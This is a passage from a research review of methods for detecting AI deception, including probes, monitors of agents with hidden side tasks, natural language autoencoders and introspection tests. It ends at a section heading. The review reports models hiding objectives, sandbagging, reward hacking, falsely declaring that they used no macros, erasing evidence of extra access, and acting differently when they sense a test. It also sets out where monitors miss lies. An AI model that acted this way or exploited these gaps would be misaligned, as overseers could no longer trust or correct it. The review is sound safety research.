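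The widest persona direction was more useful across different kinds of lie. On Llama, its average AUROC was 0.916, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others. It also beat such probes on Mistral and Gemma, which suggests that some models have a direction shared by several kinds of lie. On Qwen it did worse than the probes, averaging 0.453 against 0.559, and getting Qwen to play its roles more convincingly didn't fix this. Adding the knowledge direction made no clear difference to the average on Llama and lowered it on Gemma.

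None of these detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any model when the team set thresholds to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. Thresholds set on ordinary conversation can catch even fewer. At Llama's middle layer, a probe trained on instructed pairs had an AUROC of 0.936 on the denials about hazardous questions, but with a threshold of this kind it flagged none of the 139 lies. The lies scored higher than most honest answers to the same kind of question, but still below the threshold.

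## Testing lie detectors on verified lies and on agents at work

A probe that flags none of 139 supposed lies has failed only if all 139 really were lies. Telling a lie from an error requires evidence of what the model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, argue that most tests on models trained to lie lack this evidence.

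### Checking what a model believes

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to claim that the sky is green. The model may still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. Training may instead have changed its belief, which would make the claim a sincere error. Or the model may have learned to produce "green" after questions about the sky without representing the claim as true or false. A lie detector should flag only the first case, even though the model gives the same answer in all three.

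Evidence that a model holds a belief can come from its behaviour, for example if it acts on the belief in other situations or states it in its reasoning. It can also come from how the model acquired the belief, such as from a fact in the prompt. Evidence from the model's internals is possible in principle, but Cooney and colleagues consider it hard to obtain reliably. Each of these checks is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can test detectors only on lies that some method already exposes, and those may be easier to catch than other lies.

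Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open models that other researchers had trained to hide something. They judged that none came with strong enough evidence of what the models believed. For three families, the developers had checked only that the models behaved as intended. One of those teams wrote that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming).

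For three more families, the developers had kept the secret or the trigger out of the training data. This rules out simple memorisation but not a learned habit. For example, Liars' Bench (2025) trained models to do badly on questions whenever a prompt contained certain phrases, then tested them with new phrases related in meaning to the old ones. A model could have learned to react to that kind of phrase without any belief about its own performance. The best evidence was for models trained to assume that the user is a man or a woman, and to deny doing so.

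Many of these models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, whose answers about itself are unreliable. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained it to have. For each behaviour, 17.5% to 20% of its answers were confessions, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

Labels for lies told under pressure can be wrong too. One part of Liars' Bench counts a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question as a lie if the model answers correctly when the question seems harmless. When the Institute's team had another model check the answer key, that model disagreed with the key for 34% of the Llama answers labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The checking model makes mistakes, but if it is right in many of these cases, even a perfect lie detector would score poorly.

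### Thirteen models with checked beliefs

The team then trained seven types of model organism from each of Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One type fabricates citations on AI safety, one avoids helping with anything that could increase animal suffering, one gives Anthropic researchers uncritical praise, and one promotes itself over other models. Another believes the user is a woman, another believes the user is a man, and the last underperforms on maths questions in English. The team dropped one of the 14 models because it did not lie consistently, leaving 13.

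To train each model, the team described the behaviour in a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. It collected the base model's answers to about 2,000 questions under that prompt and had GPT-5.5 make small edits to them. It then fine-tuned the model on the edited answers without the prompt. The finished model reasons openly about its hidden behaviour but denies it when a user asks.

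To check that a model held a belief, the team mainly discarded answers whose reasoning showed no clear sign of it. But the training data contained such reasoning, so a model might only be repeating it. The team therefore wrote new tasks in which the belief should affect the answer but the question did not mention it. One asked for a French translation of a sentence beginning "Yesterday I went to the bakery". French marks the speaker's gender here, so a model that believes its user is a woman should write "allée" instead of "allé".

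The Qwen 3.6 models used the gender they had learned in 78% of these tasks and the Qwen 3.5 models in 60%, compared with 49% for a similar model from Liars' Bench. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. A model can often give an acceptable answer without using the belief, so even models that hold it would not be expected to reach 100%. The team ran this second check only on the gender and maths models, so the evidence of belief for the other four types comes only from their written reasoning.

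### Four detectors on two kinds of lie

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- A reasoning judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's reasoning and answer but not the system prompt. It rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and a score of 8 or more counts as a flag.
- The standard deception probe is a version of the one described in the previous section.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether its last message was a lie and reads the activation at its "yes" or "no". The team trained it on models that had told the truth, lied and confessed, or lied and kept denying it.
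- The unrelated-questions classifier, from *How to Catch an AI Liar*, asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie. For each one it records how much more probable the model makes "yes" than "no", and it makes its prediction from those 50 numbers.

The main measure is

balanced accuracy = (share of lies flagged + share of honest answers not flagged) / 2

A detector that never flags anything scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

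The team tested 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters on prompted lies. Each model answered trivia questions twice, once with a prompt that encouraged honesty and once with one that encouraged lying. The questions were ones the model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between balanced accuracy and a general capability index. Kimi K2.6 was one exception. It had the highest capability score, but the Did-You-Lie probe reached only 0.73 on it, below that probe's median of 0.82.

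The judge's improvement also depends on whether a model writes out its reasoning. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.98 on Kimi K2.6, which does. On models that answer directly, it was 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B and at most 0.60 for two Gemma 3 models.

Every detector did worse on the trained models. The table gives medians, except for the judge's score on prompted lies, where it gives the range over the two base models.

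| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Reasoning judge | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 | – | – |

The standard probe still scored a trained lie higher than an honest answer three times in four, yet its balanced accuracy was 0.52, close to chance. Much of the problem is the threshold, which the team set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. If the probe also flagged 1% of the honest answers in this test, it caught only about 5% of the lies.

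The standard probe's developers had earlier reported that it caught 96% of lies in a role-play dataset at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each answer. When they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2%.

To test whether training made the lies harder to detect, the team put the gender instructions in a prompt for an unmodified Qwen 3.5 27B. The standard probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still scored about 0.5, so they fail on this kind of lie whether or not it comes from training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop on the trained one.

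The judge's 0.82 overstates how well it would do on trained lies in general. The team taught these models to reason about their secrets, removed answers whose reasoning did not show the belief, and then gave the judge that same reasoning. This filter excluded lies that the judge would probably have missed. Even with this advantage, the judge's error rates on lies and on honest answers averaged 18%.

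Liars' Bench had already found near-chance accuracy for similar probes and classifiers in many settings, but doubtful labels could have explained part of that. There is better evidence of what the Institute's models believe, and the probes still did badly on them. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support a claim such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has a hidden goal". They think a weaker signal could still help an auditor who has other evidence.

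### Monitoring agents step by step

An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. If an agent denies taking an action that appears in its record, the record shows that the denial is false. Researchers can therefore often score a lie detector for agents without testing for hidden beliefs. An early study, *Among Us* (2025), had agents play a game that rewards deception. Probes trained on a model told to pretend to be dishonest reached AUROCs above 0.95 on the agents' statements.

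In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger project at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which end in a false statement that contradicts either the rest of the transcript or a well-known fact. About three-quarters of the transcripts consist of an existing conversation followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a one-word reply.

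| First answer | Reply is "Yes" | Reply is "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Honest | False |
| Inaccurate | False | Honest |

The design resembles the crossed test of rules and scenarios. Neither the first answer nor the reply alone is enough to predict the label, so a probe can't succeed by detecting only that the model lied earlier in the conversation. Based on a check by Claude Fable 5, the team estimates that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

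The team trained four kinds of probe, all of which read six layers. Two of them read a single token: an ensemble of linear probes and an ensemble of small neural networks. The other two read the whole of the final question and reply. One is a small transformer with about seven million parameters. The other, called EFC, shortens each token's activations to a list of 64 numbers, g_t, and computes both their average ḡ and their covariance,

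C = (1/n) Σ (g_t − ḡ)(g_t − ḡ)ᵀ, summed over the n tokens

The covariance shows which numbers rise and fall together. Suppose one reply has two tokens with values (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both average to (0, 0), so a probe that used only the average could not distinguish them. Their covariances differ because the two numbers move together in the first reply and in opposite directions in the second.

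To check an agent, the software adds a question after each step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" It inserts both possible replies and computes

contrast = probe score for "No" − probe score for "Yes"

If "No" scores 0.9 and "Yes" scores 0.2, the contrast is 0.7, which suggests that "No" would be the lie. Anything in the conversation that raises both scores by the same amount cancels out. The method takes more compute than a probe that only reuses existing activations, because the model has to process the question and both replies at every step.

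### Probes against monitors that see only actions

Hollinsworth and colleagues ran agents on two benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In some runs, the system prompt gave the agent a second task that the user had not asked for. A language-model judge found the first step that served this second task. The team labeled that step and all later ones as positive, and labeled earlier steps and all steps in honest runs as negative.

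The text monitors were language models that read the agent's messages and actions but not its reasoning or system prompt. The table shows recall at a 1% false positive rate on BashArena, with AUROC in brackets.

| Agent | EFC probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 as monitor | The agent's own model as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% (0.980) | 35% (0.976) | 42% (0.957) |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% (0.972) | 51% (0.967) | No usable threshold (0.866) |
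| Kimi K3 | 92% (0.991) | 48% (0.967) | 76% (0.978) |

On Qwen, the probe and Claude Haiku 5.5 had almost the same AUROC, but at a 1% false positive rate the probe caught twice as many steps as Haiku.

The probes' advantage was less consistent on SHADE-Arena. On Qwen, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor, and the EFC probe caught 73% of the positive steps at a 1% false positive rate. On Kimi K3, however, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% and the best probe 64.5%. On Nemotron, at a false positive rate of up to 5%, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 85%, Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 89%, and the best probe caught 79%. The paper's conclusion that its probes beat every action-only monitor is therefore too broad.

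Providers' safety filters also blocked some requests to some monitors, and the team counted each blocked or refused request as a flag. This put those monitors at a disadvantage that has little to do with their judgement. Claude Opus 5.5 had requests blocked or refused on about half of Qwen's positive steps and about 5% of the negative ones, so its false positive rate could not be as low as 1%.

No probe design was best on every model. EFC led on Qwen and Kimi K3, but on Nemotron it caught 29% of the positive steps in SHADE-Arena, while the linear ensemble caught 46%. The wording of the question also mattered on BashArena, where the more general question produced too many false alarms, so the team asked the agent directly about "a hidden side task." A company that doesn't know what misconduct to expect might not be able to ask such a specific question.

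Larger models were easier to monitor, up to a point. On SHADE-Arena, the best probe caught 14% of positive steps for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, 46% for the 9-billion one, and 73% to 75% for the three larger ones. More training data also helped, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off at 153,000 transcripts.

A 1% false positive rate per step is high for an agent that takes many steps. The Qwen runs on BashArena averaged 66 steps. If false alarms occurred independently, an honest run of that length would have a 48% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99^66). False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower that figure. Even so, a company could not stop an agent at every flag. The team set each threshold on the same data it used for testing, so rates in real use may differ.

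Hollinsworth and colleagues did not compare probes with monitors that read the agent's reasoning, because they expect reasoning to become less reliable as evidence in future models. They describe these monitors as the most powerful text monitors. Their results therefore support using probes where the reasoning is missing or untrustworthy, but not replacing a working reasoning monitor with them.

### Probes for reward hacking

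An agent can also reward hack, which means earning a high score on a task through a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire tested three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common agent benchmarks and reported reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark.

Goodfire's researchers computed a difference-of-means direction from simple synthetic examples of code. To interpret it, they looked for the internet passages that activated it most, and found texts about gaming speed tests and about a machine-learning system that cheated. This suggests that the direction represents something like cheating, but also shows that it responds to descriptions of cheating, so a monitor has to distinguish an agent that cheats from one that is reading or writing about it.

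Goodfire says its probes work well outside their training data and catch cases that monitors of written reasoning miss. That comparison means little without false positive rates. The share of flags that are correct would not be enough either, because where 96% of runs contain reward hacking, a detector that flagged every run would be right 96% of the time. Goodfire sells monitoring tools, so an independent test would be more convincing.

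### Why the Institute and FAR.AI reached different verdicts

Most of FAR.AI's tests on agents involve statements that the record contradicts, while the Institute's models lie about things only the model could know. This accounts for much of the difference, but Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies a reader could not identify from the transcript. In one test, they kept only questions that a model had answered the same way all ten times, then gave it a hint that pointed to another answer. In another, they asked models from Chinese developers 90 politically sensitive questions. On these, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model, although the team used only answers that a judge rated clearly truthful or clearly deceptive.

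They also tested the Qwen 3.6 27B versions of all seven of the Institute's types, and an eighth model of their own. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on the maths model. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial, which was a lie for one and true for the other. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, while a monitor given only the text could have done no better than chance.

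The median over all eight models was 0.908, well above the 0.75 that the Institute's two probes reached. FAR.AI used more varied training data and probes that read several layers, an improvement that Cooney and colleagues had suggested. But a much simpler method, which compares the probability that the model gives to a reply admitting the lie with the probability of one denying it, did just as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913. Because this method needs no training data or activations, neither the larger dataset nor the new probes can be the main reason for the high scores on these models.

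How the team asked the question and chose the cases may matter more. Comparing two inserted replies removes some of the noise that affects a probe reading only the model's own reply. The team also excluded ambiguous cases by keeping only lies that a monitor detected from the model's reasoning and honest denials that the same monitor had cleared.

The two teams also differ over what a missed lie means. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that, when asked, the maths model may not believe it underperforms. When the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The Institute found that such models reason about underperforming on 94% of maths questions, but this does not rule out Hollinsworth and colleagues' explanation, because a model could hold that belief while doing maths but not while answering questions about itself.

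The same issue arises with a model that FAR.AI trained to favour a fictional company when the system prompt says the user is an enterprise customer, and to behave like the original model when the user is on a free tier. For enterprise users, the probe separated the model's lies from honest denials almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. For free users, it flagged only 2% of the model's denials. The team suggests that the model does not believe it has the goal with free users. This is plausible given the training, but if researchers explain every miss this way, no result can count against the probe. Either way, an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would probably not find the goal.

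## Turning internal states into words for pre-release audits

Auditors examining a new model before its release often don't know what to look for, so they have no labelled examples for training a probe. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples, but someone has to interpret its features afterwards. Some researchers have therefore built tools that describe an activation in ordinary sentences.

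One kind, the activation oracle, answers questions about an activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends it for complex, open-ended questions, such as why a model backtracked. But the oracle may guess an answer from the wording of the question without reading anything from the activation. For example, it may guess "yes" if an auditor asks whether the model represents the user as Russian. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that explains an activation without being asked a question. Anthropic has used this tool to audit Claude models.

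### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns that text back into an activation. Each training step works as follows:

1. The software runs the original model on a passage, records the activation at one token of one layer, and rescales it to length 1. Call the result h.
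2. It inserts h into the verbalizer's prompt in place of one token's embedding. The verbalizer never sees the passage. It writes a description, z, of four or five short snippets.
3. The reconstructor reads only z and produces an estimate, ĥ.
4. The software computes the error, ‖h − ĥ‖², and adjusts both models. The reconstructor learns by regression to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rises as the error falls.

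The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error when always guessing the mean activation)

so 0 means that the descriptions don't help and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The trained NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Without further training, a copy of Claude produces nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word. The team therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and list what a language model would probably use to predict the next word. The team then trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This keeps the descriptions readable, but it means an NLA starts by imitating one model's guesses about another model's processing.

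### Why a false description can give a good reconstruction

Suppose a passage concerns Korean royal records and h is (0.6, 0.8). Given the true description "Korean historical records", the reconstructor might produce (0.8, 0.6), an error of 0.08. If the verbalizer adds the title of a chronicle that the passage never mentions, the reconstructor might produce (0.6, 0.8) exactly. The false detail earns a higher reward because it indicates the right kind of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw this kind of error when an NLA incorrectly described a passage about Korean history as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*.

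*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that a good reconstruction shows the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but that the text can still describe the activation wrongly.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used one released NLA's own reconstructor to test which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. The activation's own description scored higher than one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one false claim edited in, the original scored higher only 60.2% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points.

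False claims are common. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. A language-model judge that saw only the description picked the passage's true continuation from ten options at least 96.6% of the time. Yet the passage contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the descriptions' claims. This measure is strict because it counts any claim that the passage doesn't state or imply.

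When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs. The two teams used different models and counted claims differently, but neither found that more training made the descriptions more truthful.

The reward can also ignore true information. Lek and colleagues show that the smallest expected error for a description is

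2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit it. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). A description that says "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four, but the average of the remaining pair is still zero, so the best possible error stays at 2. The team's alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for narrowing the range of possible activations. It kept most of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth in unsupported claims.

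Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final training stage in which a judge rewarded true claims about the passage and penalised false ones. This made the claims more accurate, but when the judge took part throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Anthropic advises looking for themes that recur over several tokens and distrusting single details. These remedies all rest on claims that someone can check against the passage, but auditors mostly want claims about the model's reasoning, which they cannot check that way.

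### What NLAs contributed to audits of Claude

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used NLAs to suggest hypotheses and tested them by other means. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the NLA descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the prompt mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" still produced a Russian answer. The team suspected faulty training examples, and later found some with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in its original language. This discovery strongly supports their hypothesis because it doesn't depend on the NLA.

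In another test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum that equals 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and used that answer, and an attribution graph supported this account. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the team concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

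The researchers could also test a description by editing it. In a toy experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and subtracted one result from the other to get Δ. It then steered the model with

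h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. Odd answers became more common than after steering with a random direction, which suggests that the description had captured something the model used. The original behaviour was fragile, however, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview describes a training task that forbade macros. The model used a macro anyway and added a variable declaring that it had used none. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA descriptions referred to misleading a grader. Bazzani and Mossing describe another case from Anthropic's reports, in which an early version of Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra access privileges and then removed the evidence. NLA descriptions characterised the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

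In both Mythos cases, the transcript shows the misconduct, and the NLA adds a possible motive. NLAs contributed more to a finding about Claude Opus 4.8. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers used them to find training cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. Outsiders can't repeat any of this work without Claude's activations.

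### Unspoken evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's representation that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass an audit and then behave differently with users.

One of Anthropic's tests gives Claude the chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to replace it. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

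To measure this across many transcripts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each one and had a language model look for references to a test in the NLA descriptions. One reference was enough to flag a transcript. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that this method flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

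Nobody can observe directly whether a model represents a situation as a test, so the team checked whether the measure moved when it should:

- **Steering.** The team steered the model with a direction computed from prompts that mentioned testing. Adding the direction raised the measure on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the measure. This mainly shows that an NLA can read a signal the researchers put there.
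- **Realistic prompts.** Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were within the noise.

The measure is therefore useful for comparing conditions, but its percentages don't estimate how often the model is aware of a test. With 50 descriptions per transcript, if one description in a thousand falsely referred to a test, the measure would flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999^50). It can also miss awareness, as on the blackmail test, where it found less awareness than the model openly stated, apparently because the 50 tokens seldom came from the relevant passage. Reading every token would take too much compute, since an NLA writes about 500 tokens per activation, or five million for a 10,000-token transcript.

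Some descriptions of the model's internal states on SWE-bench tasks named the benchmark. Recognising a familiar format doesn't show that the model would act differently on a real task, and only an intervention can test whether it would.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic had already built a model for practising audits. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor has to discover that these behaviours all come from the model exploiting known errors in reward models.

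In earlier automated audits, agents with an SAE succeeded only if the SAE's training data included the invented documents. The SAE may have helped mainly by letting agents search for incriminating data, which would not work where no such data exists or nobody can find it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and an NLA trained on general text. Without access to the audited model's training data, the auditor found the objective in 12% to 15% of runs with the NLA and in under 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got a recipe with chocolate from the model, then read NLA descriptions in which the behaviour was identified as a known reward-model bias.

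If runs were independent, at least one of ten would find the objective 72% to 80% of the time, but the auditor would still have to recognise which report was right.

The auditor also benefited from earlier knowledge of this model. The team applied the NLA just before the model's midpoint, where previous work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs at a later layer described individual habits but not their common cause, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The team had also revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which was reasonable for its question but favours tools such as NLAs. When the auditor could search the documents from the first stage of training, that worked well and the NLA added nothing.

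### Reading single words from an activation

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a simpler method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of words instead of sentences. It starts by measuring how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ affects the final layer, at that token and later ones, and averages the effect over 1,000 prompts:

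J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Combining J_ℓ with the matrix that turns final activations into word scores gives each word a list of weights, v. Ignoring a rescaling step, a word's score for an activation h is v·h. If h is (2, 1), a word with weights (1, 0.5) scores 2.5 and one with weights (−1, 1) scores −1. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation tends, on average over many contexts, to make the model say now or later.

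The lens only multiplies the activation by fixed numbers, so its output can't contain a made-up story, as a verbalizer's can. But it covers only words that are single tokens, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

During safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the list. When the team removed those representations, the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour that it had not shown before. This result is stronger evidence than an NLA description because it shows that the representation of a test influenced the model's behaviour. The lens also produced "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one inclined to write malicious code. The researchers already knew what was wrong with both models, which made the relevant words easier to recognise.

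### Explaining ordinary behaviour

Most behaviour that an auditor wants to explain does not come from a planted objective. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviour from models' responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to look for its causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a function in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30.

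The team then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with the help of an NLA, an activation oracle or an SAE. None of the tools improved its predictions, or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

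Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit when they used NLAs to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor a better design improved the results. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) also reports that reconstructing activations more accurately does not necessarily improve the reconstruction of behaviour.

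NLAs did better at revealing what a small model had inferred but could not report. Qwen3-8B identified an essay writer's native language more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the essay alone, so an auditor should compare an NLA with a strong model that reads the same text.

Editing the prompt and rerunning the model is still the direct way to test what caused its behavior. An automated investigation of this kind costs about $1 to $2, according to Karvonen and colleagues.

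### Asking the model about itself

An auditor could also ask a model directly about its internal state, but checking the answer requires knowing what that state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic solved this by adding a direction for a known concept, such as "bread", to the model's activations. He then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and what it was about. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injection before its own output could have revealed it, then named the concept. Lindsey warns that the rest of such an answer may still be made up.

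*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. The table gives each model's rate at its best layer, excluding incoherent answers.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed an injection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the concept correctly | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms with no injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
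| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

When the models guessed the injected concept wrong, they tended to name common, concrete words unrelated to it. If they could read the concept, their wrong guesses should at least be related to it, such as "toast" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is.

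Even when Qwen names the injected concept correctly, many of those answers may not be reports of an internal state either. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as before, but for injections at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. This suggests that the injected direction had been making the word more likely while the model wrote its answer.

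Even when a model says it has detected an injection, the answer needs checking. At one setting, Qwen also said in 29% of its answers that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported real injections more often than that, so some of the detection seems genuine. At many other layers, though, it said "yes" as often when asked whether a different model had received an injection as when asked about itself.

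A model's denials are also unreliable. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied nearly all concept injections, although its activations contained a clear signal of them. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

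With the same document, the model's answers gave 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the team had injected, up from 0.61 without it. Perfect identification would give 3.17 bits, so the answers partly reflected the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this experiment doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from being more likely to say it.

These experiments use artificial disturbances, and a model might report the causes of its ordinary decisions more or less accurately than it reports those disturbances. Until tests show which, auditors should treat a model's explanation of itself as a hypothesis. They can use reruns like the bank's to check its stated reason for refusing a loan. If it denies having a hidden aim, they should keep investigating.

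Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour, and scored the predictions against the edit's actual effect. The predictions improved substantially, including on kinds of prompt not in the training data. Training the models to write open-ended explanations, which are closer to what an auditor would read, gave weaker and more mixed results.

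## Finding and reducing sycophancy through internal representations

Researchers can usually detect sycophancy, unlike a hidden aim, by asking a model the same question with and without the user's opinion and comparing the answers. It is harder to determine where in the model the opinion takes effect, and whether editing the activations can prevent that effect without causing other damage.

### Giving in, echoing and flattering

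Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for several behaviours. In factual sycophancy, a model endorses a claim it would otherwise recognise as false because the user seems to believe it. This can happen in the model's first answer, or after the user challenges a correct one. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) defines opinion sycophancy as a model first taking a neutral position on a matter of opinion, then adopting the user's view under pressure.

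A model can flatter a user without agreeing with them. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes excessive praise of the person, how they worked, and the result. Most of the excessive praise it found was of the result, such as calling a mediocre essay outstanding.

One answer can both flatter the user and repeat the user's mistake. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) give the example "You are brilliant. I think 18-12 = 5". They call agreement genuine if the user's claim is true, and sycophantic if the claim is false and the model gives the right answer when nobody states an opinion.

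### What OpenAI's tests missed

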